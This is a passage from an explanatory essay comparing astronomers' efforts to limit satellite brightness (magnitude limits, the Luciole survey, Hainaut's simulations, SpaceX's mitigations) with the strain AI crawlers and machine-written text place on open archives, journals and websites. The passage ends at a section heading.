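# Protecting shared scientific and knowledge resources from private deployments: what astronomers' dealings with satellite operators show about AI

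## Shared knowledge resources and how private use damages them

A shared knowledge resource is something that many people rely on to find things out and that no single user controls. The night sky is the oldest example, since every observatory and amateur astronomer observes the same one. Open archives are much newer. *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) lists the big ones that librarians, volunteers and researchers have built over thirty years: an archive of vanished web pages, a free encyclopedia, open directories of software and freely accessible stores of scientific work. The scientific literature also belongs here, because researchers can only build on results they can find and trust. So does web search, although private companies run the search engines, because people share the open web behind them and the ability to find things in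 it.

Each of these resources has keepers, the bodies that maintain it or speak for its users, such as observatories, repositories, journals and learned societies. Each also has operators, the companies or people whose deployments affect it. Astronomers have been trying to restrain satellite companies since 2019. The keepers of archives, journals and websites face a newer group of operators, the companies that build and run AI systems.

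### Satellites and the magnitude scale

In May 2019 the US rocket company SpaceX launched the first batch of Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground). Satellites at that height are still sunlit after nightfall on the ground, and they leave bright streaks in long-exposure telescope images. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut 2026) recounts how streaks soon spoiled wide-field images and astronomers began to organise in response. Roughly 2,000 satellites circled the Earth before the 2019 launch. Starlink alone passed 10,000 in March 2026, according to Scientific American, and on 26 November 2026 the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages), listed 17,316 active satellites, of which 11,177 were Starlinks. McDowell's list of planned satellites stood at about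 1.77 million in February. Many of those will probably never fly, but the plans explain why astronomers worry more about the next decade than the last one.

Astronomers measure how bright a satellite looks in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of exactly 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. For two objects with magnitudes m₁ and m₂, the first is 10^(0.4 × (m₂ − m₁)) times as bright as the second. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites need very large antennas because they connect directly to ordinary phones. Hainaut gives their brightness as about magnitude 3.12, adjusted to a standard height of 550 km. Astronomers want satellites to stay fainter than magnitude 7, roughly the limit of the naked eye under a perfect sky. The difference is 3.88 magnitudes, so a BlueBird is about 10^(0.4 × 3.88),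 or 36, times as bright as the limit. By the same arithmetic, a company that promises to make its satellites one magnitude fainter is promising to cut their light by about 60 percent.

### Why AI companies need the open web

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text. Training one takes far more writing than a company could commission, so developers gather it from the web with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, a paper that came out of a European Commission workshop, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) say that today's generative models would not exist without openly available forums, encyclopedias, code and papers.

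Text that people wrote before the arrival of language models is especially valuable because training a model on the output of other models can degrade it. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026), a post about running the servers that hold the source code of the Linux operating system, gives this as the main explanation for crawlers' interest in the Linux archives, which are public and easy to filter down to the years before AI.

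### Public goods, common-pool resources and externalities

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and how hard it is to keep people out. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives examples of each class. A doughnut is a private good, since eating it uses it up and the baker can refuse to hand it over. A country club can also turn people away, but one member's visit takes little from another's. It is hard to keep people from using a public good, such as a sunset or common knowledge, and using it leaves no less for others. It is equally hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, such as a library or the water in an irrigation system, but each person's use leaves less for everyone else.

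When it is hard to keep people out of a resource, they are tempted to free ride, using it and leaving the upkeep to others. This affects both public goods and common-pool resources. Common-pool resources have the added problem that people can crowd, overuse or pollute them.

Knowledge seems to be the purest public good. Levine, in a chapter for a later book by Hess and Ostrom, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that "he who receives an idea from me, receives instruction himself without lessening mine". Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison with traditional commons but argues that knowledge differs from them fundamentally. That seems right, at least for ideas, because using a theorem doesn't deplete it the way grazing can deplete a pasture.

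Hess and Ostrom distinguish ideas from the artifacts that record them and the facilities that store them. Unlike ideas, the artifacts and facilities can run short. Reading an encyclopedia article does not use it up, but the server that delivers it can answer only so many requests a second. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, wrote, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not", in a statement reprinted by Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025).

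Reviewers' time runs short in the same way. Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks other researchers to check it, normally without pay. In *The tragedy of the reviewer commons*, five journal editors (Hochberg, Chase and colleagues, 2009) guessed that each published paper used up between five and ten reviewers, because leading journals rejected more than 60 percent of submissions and authors then tried elsewhere. Their guess predates language models by more than a decade, so the shortage did not begin with AI. Readers' trust is the hardest of these resources to measure. Readers misled by several plausible pages will start to doubt sound ones too, and the writers of the sound pages can do little about it.

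The night sky is a less obvious case. Looking at it takes nothing from anyone, so among astronomers it is like Hess and Ostrom's sunset. But launching bright objects into it spoils the view for everyone, which makes it a common-pool resource between astronomers and satellite companies. Observatories used to escape city lights by moving to remote mountains. *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024), the position paper of the International Astronomical Union's centre for protecting the sky from satellite constellations (IAU CPS), points out that no place on Earth offers an escape from satellites.

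What drives the overuse is usually an externality: a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A satellite company pays for its rockets but not for the observing time that its satellites spoil. Peer review offers a neat formal version. In the model of Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, an author submits to a top journal whenever

v × a > c

where v is the value to the author of publishing there, a is the chance of acceptance and c is the author's own cost of submitting. The reviewers' hours appear nowhere in the inequality. Authors who behave quite reasonably will therefore send in more papers than the reviewers can handle, and journals that rely on unpaid work cannot raise wages to recruit more of them. Bergstrom and Gross show that the problem can then feed itself. Overstretched reviewers judge less accurately, weak papers stand a better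 chance, and more authors try their luck.

The biologist Garrett Hardin named this pattern the tragedy of the commons in 1968 and concluded that only government control or private ownership could prevent it. Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin's pasture was open to everyone, while many real commons are not. Ostrom found that a defined group often manages a resource well when it can exclude outsiders and set its own rules. But nobody can exclude outsiders from the sky, and the people who run open archives have mostly chosen not to exclude anyone.

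### Overload, contamination and diversion

Private use does damage of three kinds. They call for different remedies, and a single operator can cause all of them.

Overload means more traffic, or more submissions, than a keeper can handle. Ryabitsev measured it on the Linux servers in August 2026. At any moment, 14 processor cores across five sites were doing nothing but turning records of code changes into web pages for crawlers, which took more computing than all legitimate use. The main Linux project contains about 1.48 million recorded changes, and the servers hold some 922 variant copies of it, so a crawler that follows every link finds several billion addresses that lead mostly to the same material. Anyone can instead download the entire history directly, using a small fraction of the resources. The crawlers' owners have little reason to do so, because someone else pays for the wasteful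 method.

Older figures from Wikimedia are consistent with this. Noroozian and colleagues cite the foundation's April 2025 report that crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, and that bandwidth for images and other media had grown by half since January 2024. Crawlers were also accessing the foundation's bug tracker and code review pages.

Contamination means bad material mixed in with good, so that users have to sort one from the other. Satellite streaks in telescope images are a clear example. *Space Telescopes Are Now Overwhelmed by Satellite Trails* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center found at least one trail in 73.3 percent of the images that the SPHEREx space telescope took between May and September 2025. This figure does not measure how much of each image the trails ruined, and for many purposes the rest remains usable.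 Streaks also have a recognizable shape, so software can often find them and mask them out.

Machine-written text is harder to deal with because it resembles human writing. Noroozian and colleagues describe convincing articles that contain factual errors and faulty sourcing. They expect the burden to fall most heavily on small communities, such as editors of minority-language encyclopedias, which have few people to check articles. This also affects AI developers, whose crawlers collect the bad text along with the good.

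Diversion means that users, income or contributions go somewhere other than the source. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) describes how AI tools take a site's content and answer readers themselves, so the site loses the visits and the revenue that came with them. The best measurement is of lost contributions. Noroozian and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25 percent relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. This comparison excludes the effect of anything that was reducing activity on such sites everywhere.

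Stack Overflow kept working and its old answers stayed online, but people posted fewer new ones. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that much public knowledge is a by-product of private effort, so a tool that spares people the effort also reduces the by-product. The size of the loss depends on how much people actually reduce their own effort, which theory alone cannot determine.

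Slowing crawlers down may end a website's overload, but the site can still lose readers to an AI system that has already copied its pages.

### The remedies

Keepers have six main remedies, and most have been in use both in astronomy and on the web.

- Voluntary mitigation is a change that an operator makes without any legal duty to make it. SpaceX, for instance, covers the underside of its satellites with a coating that reflects sunlight away from the Earth. On the web, the equivalent is a crawler whose owner obeys robots.txt, a text file in which a site states what crawlers may fetch.
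- Technical self-defence is what keepers do on their own. Astronomers schedule observations around satellites and mask the trails. For websites, the digital rights group EFF recommends keeping ready-made copies of pages, so that each request costs less, and limiting how fast any one visitor can download. Blunter blocking has a price, as Noroozian and colleagues warn, because it can also shut out researchers and web archives.
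- Payment makes the operator bear some of the cost. Wikimedia steers heavy users towards a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which is meant to help sustain its projects. IAU CPS asks governments for money to offset the harm to observatories, which helps astronomers but leaves the bill with taxpayers.
- An agreement sets out terms that both sides accept. It may be a statement of good intentions or a contract that a court will enforce, and the difference matters a great deal.
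- A licence condition is a duty that an authority attaches to its permission to operate. The American Astronomical Society, in AAS's *Threats to Dark & Quiet Skies by Satellite Constellations* (2026), describes mitigation so far as largely voluntary and wants licensing to require it.
- A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The same society supports the Dark and Quiet Skies Act, a bipartisan US bill on satellite interference.

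The later items on the list generally require leverage, meaning that another party can refuse something the operator needs, such as a licence, data or access to a market. An observatory has no leverage of its own, because a satellite company needs nothing from it. A website has only weak leverage. Wikimedia could in principle refuse to serve AI crawlers, but it considers restricting access to Wikipedia contrary to its mission, and it has trouble telling crawlers apart because anyone can pretend to be "AIbot".

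## Measuring the harm and setting a limit

A licence condition or agreement is useful only if someone has first specified how much harm is too much. In May 2019 astronomers had alarming photographs of satellite streaks but no numerical limit to give a satellite company. About a year later they had one, mostly from work on a single telescope.

### Where magnitude 7 came from

The telescope was the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, then still under construction and built to photograph the whole visible sky repeatedly for ten years. It has an 8.4-metre mirror and a 3,200-megapixel camera, and each picture covers more than forty times the area of the full Moon. This lets it find faint objects quickly but also makes it unusually likely to photograph satellites. Its scientists began working with SpaceX engineers in 2019, and two of the engineers co-wrote the resulting paper.

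In *Mitigation of LEO Satellite Brightness and Trail Effects*, Tyson, Ivezić and colleagues (2020) simulated a month in which the telescope dodged satellites by pausing for ten seconds whenever one was about to cross its view, and abandoned a target after three failed attempts. The telescope made 22,662 observations without dodging. With dodging, it made 18,255 when there were 12,000 satellites in orbit and only 5,956, about a quarter of the original number, when there were 48,000. Losing three quarters of the observations is worse than having streaks in the images, so the satellites themselves had to become fainter.

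How faint the satellites needed to be depended on the camera's electronics. Rubin's camera has 189 sensor chips, which turn light into electrons. Each chip has 16 segments, and the electronics read all 16 at once through cables that run close together. A strong signal in one segment leaks slightly into the others, an effect called crosstalk. One satellite therefore leaves its real trail and several fainter ghost trails beside it.

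Software can subtract the ghosts if the size of the leak is known exactly. To measure it, the team projected a thin line of light onto a chip of the same type in the laboratory and took several thousand exposures, varying the line's brightness from 100 to 250,000 electrons per pixel. Only about five parts in ten thousand leaked, but this matters because Rubin's targets are so faint. A trail of 10,000 electrons per pixel can leak about 5 into a neighbouring segment, while the faint galaxies that Rubin will count by the billion average only about 12. Above roughly 5,000 to 10,000 electrons per pixel, the ghosts became disproportionately large and variable, and the team's correction method stopped being reliable.

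Finally, the team had to convert electrons into magnitudes. In its simulations, one of the first Starlinks, at about magnitude 4.5 and an altitude of 550 km, left a trail of about 40,000 electrons per pixel. A satellite at magnitude 7 is 2.5 magnitudes fainter, or a tenth as bright, so its trail would be about 4,000 electrons per pixel, just inside the range that the software can correct.

So the number is the brightness at which one camera's ghosts become manageable. The trail itself remains, at about 100 times the noise in the background sky, and astronomers still have to cut it out of the picture. Tyson and colleagues also limited their conclusion to fewer than about 48,000 satellites, orbiting at roughly 500 to 600 km, all darkened to magnitude 7.

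In 2020 SATCON1, a workshop of astronomers, satellite industry representatives and policy-makers, recommended magnitude 7 as the limit for all operators, and the IAU later endorsed it. Magnitude 7 is also roughly the naked-eye limit, so satellites that meet it can't be seen with the naked eye. Hainaut calls this overlap "a welcome coincidence". It has probably helped the limit politically, since the case for it doesn't rest only on one observatory's cables.

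### The formula, and why higher satellites must be fainter

For satellites at or below 550 km the limit is a flat magnitude 7. Above that height it is

V > 7.0 + 2.5 × log₁₀(h / 550 km)

where V is the satellite's visual magnitude as seen from the ground and h is its altitude. Larger magnitudes are fainter, so the satellite's magnitude has to be above the result. At 630 km the ratio is 1.145 and its logarithm is 0.059, which gives a limit of 7.15. At 1,200 km the ratio is 2.18 and the limit is 7.85.

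The limit is stricter for higher satellites because they cross the sky more slowly. A satellite twice as high spends about twice as long over each pixel and leaves twice as much light there. To leave the same trail it has to look half as bright, and the factor of 2.5 in the formula expresses this. Higher satellites still meet the limit more easily, because doubling the distance cuts their light to a quarter and the limit only requires cutting it to half. A satellite that just met the limit at 550 km would have a magnitude of about 8.7 at 1,200 km, which is fainter than the required 7.85.

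The limit also depends on focus. Telescopes focus on very distant objects, so a low satellite is slightly blurred and its light spreads over a wide trail. A higher satellite is sharper, so its light falls on fewer pixels. Tyson and colleagues included this effect in their simulation and concluded that a satellite at 1,200 km should be about magnitude 8 or fainter, which is slightly stricter than the formula's limit.

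Engineers cannot specify parts by magnitude, astronomers' measure of brightness, and a satellite's brightness changes with its angle to the Sun. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (Kandula, Kelvin and colleagues, 2025) therefore restates the goal as a limit on reflected power. Under its proposal, a two-metre satellite directly overhead at 1,000 km would reflect less than 23.3 watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle) between 553 and 690 nanometres, with similar ceilings in four other colour bands. Designers can check materials against these limits before launch.

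### The Luciole survey

Checking compliance was harder than setting the limit. Most campaigns had pointed telescopes at modest numbers of satellites chosen in advance. For *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026) instead recorded whatever passed overhead, using Luciole, a system of off-the-shelf video cameras adapted from a meteor-recording network. Six cameras at Elginfield Observatory in Ontario watched fixed patches of sky at 25 frames a second for 36 nights in October and November 2024. In 230 clear hours they collected 24,812 tracks of 5,118 satellites. The team matched the tracks to public orbit data, used background stars to measure each satellite's brightness to within about 0.15 magnitudes, and compared the result with the limit for its altitude.

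The rate of compliance with the brightness limit depends heavily on the denominator. As a share of recorded passes, compliance is very low. In the twilight hours, the cameras recorded 15,591 passes by objects of all kinds, and 14,997 of them (96 percent) were brighter than the limit. Over the whole survey, 7,074 of Starlink's 7,422 recorded passes (95 percent) were brighter than the limit.

But cameras record bright satellites more easily than faint ones. Luciole detected all satellites only down to magnitude 6.15, well brighter than the limit, so it missed most of those that met the limit. Rayworth and colleagues therefore also calculated the number of possible passes, the times when public orbit data placed a sunlit object in view of a working camera under a clear sky. Starlink exceeded the limit on about 25 percent of possible passes. OneWeb, an internet constellation that orbits at 1,200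 km, exceeded it on 85 percent of recorded passes but about 6 percent of possible ones. Guowang, a Chinese constellation, had only 18 recorded passes and exceeded the limit on all of them, compared with more than half of its possible passes.

Possible passes are the fairer basis for judging an operator. They also suit a regulator assessing an expansion, because the percentage should stay the same if a company launches more satellites of the same design. But 25 percent probably understates Starlink's share. Satellites between magnitudes 6.15 and 7 break the limit, and the calculation counts those that the cameras missed as compliant. When Rayworth and colleagues corrected the overall traffic for missed objects, they got about 1.65 times as many satellites brighter than magnitude 7 as the cameras had recorded. If Starlink's missed passes followed the same pattern, its true share would be nearer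 40 percent. That estimate is rough, but it shows that a company and its critics could correctly calculate 25, 40 and 95 percent from the same 36 nights of observations.

The survey covers one site and one autumn. It also mostly leaves out newly launched satellites, which tend to be brighter while they climb to their working orbits, so it understates the worst cases.

### The twilight window

Satellites stay sunlit after the ground goes dark, but as the night goes on, the Earth's shadow climbs and covers the lower ones. Luciole recorded the vast majority of its tracks within two hours of sunset or sunrise.

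Rayworth and colleagues modelled this window for other places and altitudes. For satellites at 550 km, it lasts about 3.3 hours a night, evening and morning combined, throughout the year at latitudes up to 35 degrees. At 350 to 480 km it lasts between 2 and 3.6 hours. At 1,200 km, where OneWeb's satellites orbit, it lasts between 7 and 10 hours, most of the night, so their good record on brightness comes with much longer exposure. Many astronomers can tolerate interference at twilight, but those who search for asteroids near the Sun's direction can only look then, and some of those asteroids could hit the Earth.

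Rayworth and colleagues also use the survey to forecast satellite trails in Rubin's images. They estimate that 0.00556 satellites brighter than magnitude 7 cross each square degree of sky per minute during twilight. Rubin's field is 9.62 square degrees and an exposure lasts 30 seconds, to which they add about four seconds for satellites already crossing the field when it starts. This gives 0.03 bright satellites per exposure. But Rubin can record moving satellites as faint as about magnitude 11.5, and they estimate that there are 11.4 times as many objects down to that brightness. That raises the forecast to 0.34 trails per exposure, or about one trail for every three exposures.

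The last step is the weakest, because the cameras could not see such faint objects and the team inferred their numbers from radar measurements of size. If the estimate is roughly right, more than 90% of the trails in Rubin's twilight images will come from objects fainter than magnitude 7. Full compliance would remove the worst trails and most of the ghosts but would hardly change the number of trails.

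### Why a limit on each satellite is not enough

Magnitude 7 is a per-unit limit, so it caps the harm from one satellite but not the number of satellites. A total limit caps the combined harm from all operators' satellites. Websites have the same problem when a thousand crawlers each stay within their own download allowance.

Hainaut, who works at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), tested both kinds of limit in a 2026 simulation. The model spreads satellites over realistic orbits, discards those below the horizon or in the Earth's shadow, and calculates how many trails cross an average image. In the model, FORS2, a camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile, represents ordinary cameras on large telescopes, with a small field of view and exposures totalling 300 seconds. Rubin's camera represents instruments that suffer from ghosts. All the main results are for a time well into the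 night, when the Sun is 21 degrees below the horizon.

Hainaut judged the losses by a standard that observatories already apply to themselves. The Very Large Telescope loses up to about 3 percent of its time to equipment failure, and its managers accept this because more maintenance would cost too much. Satellites that spoil more than 3 percent of the average image would therefore do more damage than the telescope's own breakdowns. In the table, the lower figure is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the higher one is for a telescope pointing 30 degrees above the horizon towards the Sun. A dash means the study lists no result for that combination.

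| Satellites in orbit | Magnitude at 550 km | Image lost, ordinary camera | Image lost, Rubin camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 | 7 | 0.14–0.6% | – |
| 1 million | 7 | 6–16% | 1.1–2.9% |
| 1 million | 6 | – | 39–100% |
| 3,000 large phone satellites | 2 | 0.01–0.04% | 1.6–6% |
| 5,000 space mirrors | −4.3 | 0.02–0.07% | 3–12% |
| 50,000 space mirrors | −4.3 | 0.2–0.7% | 31–100% |

Astronomers can tolerate the nuisance of about 60,000 satellites if all of them meet the limit. Together they add a negligible amount, about one ten-thousandth, to the natural brightness of the sky. A million satellites of the same brightness, the number SpaceX proposes for orbital data centres, would leave an average of four trails across an ordinary 300-second image taken straight overhead, and more than eleven lower in the sky. Half of SpaceX's satellites would be in orbits that make them visible only around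 twilight, but Hainaut assumed an even spread. The real plan might therefore do less harm in the middle of the night than the table suggests.

The table also shows that the two limits protect different instruments. With a million satellites at magnitude 7, Rubin does fairly well because its exposures are short, although the model assumes 15-second exposures and Rubin now plans 30-second ones. At magnitude 6 it loses at least 39 percent of each image, because every trail also produces ghosts. For an ordinary camera, the number of trails matters much more than a difference of one magnitude. A regulator who enforced only the per-unit limit would protect Rubin but not ordinary cameras.

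Hainaut concludes that the total should stay below about 100,000 satellites, even if all of them meet the limit. Losses grow in proportion to the number of satellites. A million would spoil up to 28 percent of an ordinary camera's image in the worst parts of the sky, so 100,000 would spoil up to about 2.8 percent, just under the 3 percent allowed. Overhead, the loss would be far smaller. So 100,000 is a reasonable ceiling but not a sharp threshold, and an astronomer who could avoid the crowded parts of the sky might accept more. Studies of fainter objects might need fewer. Hainaut counts a strip 5 arcseconds wide as lost along each trail (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while Tyson and colleagues would cut out as much as 60 arcseconds around the brighter early Starlinks when measuring faint galaxies.

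Mallama, Karpov and Cole (2026) reached a similar result in *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy*, using 32 million brightness measurements that a robotic observatory in Russia made during 2025. They calculated that a five-second image five degrees across has a 4 percent chance of catching an object brighter than magnitude 7. With a hundred times as many satellites, the chance rises to nearly 100 percent for several hours a night, assuming that future satellites resemble today's in brightness and altitude. The two studies are not wholly separate, as Hainaut and two of these three researchers are affiliated with IAU CPS, but the other study used simulated orbits rather than observed satellites.

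Space mirrors are a different problem because they would brighten the whole sky, which software cannot mask. Reflect Orbital plans to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it down from orbit, with more than 5,000 satellites by 2030 and more than 50,000 by 2035. Hainaut assumed mirrors of about 3,000 square metres, none of them aimed at an observatory. Each would still scatter enough light to look about as bright as Venus, and the atmosphere would spread that light across the sky. In the model, 5,000 mirrors brighten the natural night sky by 20 to 30 percent. With 50,000, the increase is 200 to 300 percent, which leaves the world's best sites with something like a suburban sky. Added light at an observatory site should be below 1 percent. The exact figures depend on how much light an unfurled mirror scatters, which Hainaut had to guess because the company has not published its specifications.

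Altitude gives another reason to measure whole constellations. According to Kandula and colleagues, lowering Starlink's satellites from 550 km to 350 km would put 40 percent fewer bright satellites in Rubin's view, because the Earth's shadow would hide them sooner. Each trail would be only about 5 percent brighter per unit of area, since lower satellites move faster and look more blurred. Rubin would clearly benefit. But a satellite at exactly magnitude 7 would look almost a full magnitude brighter at 350 km because it is closer, and would break the per-satellite limit. The operator would then be rated worse for a change that helped Rubin. Kandula and colleagues want measures for whole constellations, such as the number of streaks and brief flashes, in addition to the magnitude limit.

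Measurements of the harm should also count satellites travelling to and from their working orbits. To maintain a fleet of 100,000 satellites that each last five years, operators must launch about 50 a day and bring down as many. These satellites are often brighter than those in their working orbits, but most brightness recommendations have concentrated on the working phase.

### Dividing a total limit

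Unlike a per-unit limit, a total limit has to be divided among operators. In radio astronomy, international rules let one satellite constellation spoil up to 2 percent of a radio telescope's data in protected bands, and all constellations together up to 5 percent. Three constellations that each used their full 2 percent would reach 6 percent. IAU CPS points out that no procedure exists for sharing the burden among them, so every operator can obey its own limit while their combined interference exceeds the total limit.

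Allotting each operator a number of satellites would count a dark one the same as a bright one. On Hainaut's figures, 2,000 satellites at magnitude 6 would make Rubin lose 3 percent of its images, while an ordinary camera can tolerate about 100,000 at magnitude 7. The comparison is loose because the cameras differ, but it suggests that one satellite a magnitude too bright can use up as much of the allowance as dozens of compliant ones. Hall's *Semi-Empirical Metrics to Measure the Effects of Large Satellite Constellations on Astronomy* proposed a single score that combines number and brightness by estimating how many sunlit satellites above the limit an observer should expect overhead at any moment. The score works well for comparing bright constellations, but a million satellites that narrowly met the limit would score close to zero. The fraction of an average image lost to trails seems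 a better unit, because every visible satellite adds to it and operators can fit more satellites into their allotment by making them darker.

There are three obvious ways to hand out the shares.

**First come, first served** is the simplest rule, and it is roughly what happens now. Each operator launches until the budget runs out. This needs no negotiation and protects investments that companies have already made, but it rewards speed. SpaceX already has nearly two thirds of all active satellites, and a cap on these terms would encourage it and other operators to launch faster before the cap was reached. Countries without a space industry today would have no share left. If shares went to those who filed plans first, companies would file for constellations they never meant to build. Time limits would reduce these problems, since satellites last only about five years and a share could expire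 with the satellites that use it.

Whether **equal shares** would be fairer depends on who receives them. McDowell's list contains 33 large planned constellations, so a cap of 100,000 satellites would give each about 3,000. Starlink already has several times that number in orbit, while OneWeb's original plan needed only 648. Companies could also split themselves up to collect more shares. Equal shares for each country would prevent that and give poorer countries a stake, but most governments would have no use for their shares except to sell them to the large operators.

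**An auction** would make operators pay for the harm they cause, and the money could pay observatories for lost images and better software. It would also move shares to the companies that value them most. The usual objection is that the richest operators would win, and a university or a small country with a useful satellite would lose to an internet company. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has the right to sell the shares. IAU CPS reads the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the use of space, as giving no space activity priority over another, and no international body has the power to ration brightness. A single government could auction shares to the companies it licenses, but a company that lost the bidding could apply for a licence in another country.

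## Winning voluntary changes from satellite operators

In 2020 astronomers could ask satellite companies to meet magnitude 7, but could not require it. SpaceX has nevertheless changed its satellites several times to make them fainter. In a presentation for astronomers, SpaceX explained why reaching magnitude 7 is hard. A satellite at that magnitude reflects about as much light as a small white box with a face of 0.08 square metres, slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper. The first Starlinks had a surface of about 26 square metres, most of it solar panel. SpaceX therefore had to reduce the light reaching the ground from almost every visible part, including the wiring.

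### Dark paint and sun visors

The first Starlinks had nothing to reduce their brightness because SpaceX had not foreseen the problem. In their working orbits at 550 km, they averaged magnitude 5.05, about six times the brightness limit.

SpaceX first tried dark paint, coating a test satellite called DarkSat in 2020 with a material that absorbs sunlight. *Assessment of Brightness Mitigation Practices for Starlink Satellites* (Mallama, Hornig and colleagues, 2023) reports that two teams of observers found DarkSat dimmer than an ordinary Starlink and a third found it brighter. DarkSat also absorbed so much sunlight that it overheated, and SpaceX abandoned the idea. SpaceX's own account, in *Second Generation Starlink Satellites*, mentions only that the paint worked less well than the company had hoped.

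SpaceX next added a visor to keep sunlight off the underside of the satellite, which faces observers on the ground. The first full batch of these VisorSats, launched in August 2020, averaged magnitude 6.43, about 3.6 times fainter than the originals but still too bright to meet the limit. They also flared more often, which an average magnitude doesn't show. Mallama and colleagues report a surge of more than half a magnitude every 129 seconds on average, compared with every 622 seconds for the original design.

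SpaceX then gave up the visor. It wanted its next model, version 1.5, to pass data between satellites by laser, and the visors blocked the beams. Scientific American's *Can Astronomers and Satellite Operators Learn to Share the Sky?* gives a different reason, which may also be true, that visors created too much drag in the thin air at that height. Version 1.5 averaged magnitude 5.67, about twice as bright as VisorSat. That average comes from only 268 measurements, compared with 40,000 for VisorSat, but a separate survey in Arizona ranked the three models in the same order of brightness.

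### Mirrors, black parts and turned panels

Version 1.5 was still fainter than the original because SpaceX had covered its underside with a mirror film. A matte surface scatters sunlight in all directions, including towards the ground, while a mirror reflects it in one direction. From 550 km up, the Earth's horizon lies about 23 degrees below the horizontal. The Earth blocks any sunlight from below that, so light reaches a satellite's underside at no more than 23 degrees to the horizontal. A mirror facing straight down reflects the light at the same shallow angle, so it passes over the opposite horizon and out into space.

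Mirrors fail in some positions. Just before a satellite enters the Earth's shadow, the reflected light passes close to the ground, and any imperfection in the film spreads some of it to observers there. SpaceX found that satellites with mirrored undersides are much dimmer than those with visors for most of the pass but brighter at that moment. Mirrors can also reflect the daylit side of the Earth towards observers in twilight, which brightens satellites low in the sky near the Sun, a region where astronomers search for dangerous asteroids.

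The film is quite cheap to make because SpaceX used commercially available parts and processes. The hard part was making it smooth enough. The second version scatters 50 times less stray light than the first.

SpaceX blackened some parts that are not flat or do not face the right way for a mirror. It put black tape over wiring and used black plastic and paint on dishes and exposed metal. The paint produces a glint five times weaker than the paint it replaced. But black parts absorb heat, so SpaceX had to qualify many components for higher temperatures and add material to soak up the heat. SpaceX also concedes that black surfaces are brighter than mirrors and make the satellite less efficient. Teslarati reported that SpaceX also replaced the white backing between its solar cells with dark red, which made the panels hotter and reduced their performance.

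Turning the solar panels seems to have been SpaceX's largest sacrifice. While satellites climb to their working orbits, SpaceX tilts them so that their flat surfaces lie edge-on to the Sun. Observers found this made them ten times fainter, after adjusting for distance. In the working orbit, a newer satellite approaching the line between day and night turns its panels so that people below see only the dark side. The panels then collect less sunlight. SpaceX said that power and network efficiency were "reduced significantly", though it gave no figure. SpaceX's *Toward Keeping Skies Dark and Quiet* (2025) advises operators to build oversized panels to make up for the loss.

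SpaceX combined the better film, the black paint and the turned panels in the Mini, which it began launching in 2023. The Mini is smaller than the full-size model planned to follow it, but its surface of 116 square metres is 4.4 times that of the original Starlink, and astronomers expected it to be much brighter. Instead it averaged magnitude 6.36 at 550 km. Adjusted to the same distance, a Mini is about 3.4 times fainter than an original Starlink, so each square metre reflects roughly a fifteenth as much light to the ground. This is the best evidence that the design changes make satellites fainter.

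The first measurements of Minis with these measures in use averaged 7.06, which would have met the limit. The observers later concentrated on the angles at which Minis are brightest, which probably explains part of the fall to 6.36. A company that wanted a flattering average could concentrate on the angles at which they are faintest.

### Lower orbits and larger satellites

Since then the averages have mostly become worse. SpaceX moved new Minis from 550 km to 485 km and then 450 km, where they averaged 6.24 and 5.97. Their brightness adjusted to 1,000 km was almost the same, but they were closer to the observer. The Rubin simulations showed that lower satellites may still do less harm to a telescope, because the Earth's shadow hides them sooner.

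That argument has its own limits. In January 2026 the American Astronomical Society, commenting on SpaceX's plan for 15,000 satellites below 400 km, pointed out that low satellites are brightest in twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids, and that in summer they stay sunlit for much of the night at latitudes above 45 degrees. A large enough increase in the number of satellites could also cancel the benefit of lower orbits.

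The Direct-to-Cell model, which connects to ordinary phones, averaged magnitude 5.16 at about 350 km, almost as bright as the original Starlink. Mallama and Cole (2025), in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, attribute the brightness of the low-flying models to their smaller distance. Their figures suggest that distance is only part of the reason for Direct-to-Cell. The satellite looks 1.2 magnitudes brighter than a Mini at 550 km, and 0.75 of that remains after adjusting both to the same distance, which means it reflects about twice as much light towards observers as an ordinary Mini.

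A satellite's brightness can change over time even if nobody modifies it. In *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*, Mallama (2026) followed 34 VisorSats using measurements from a robotic observatory in Russia. Their distance-adjusted brightness rose by 0.6 magnitudes between 2021 and 2026, reversing nearly half of the dimming from the visor. OneWeb's satellites faded by 0.4 magnitudes over the same years. Ageing doesn't seem to explain the fading, because OneWeb satellites launched in October 2024 were about as faint as those launched before 2022. Mallama asked both operators but could not find the cause. A regulator who tested satellites only when they were new would have missed both trends.

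### How other operators compare

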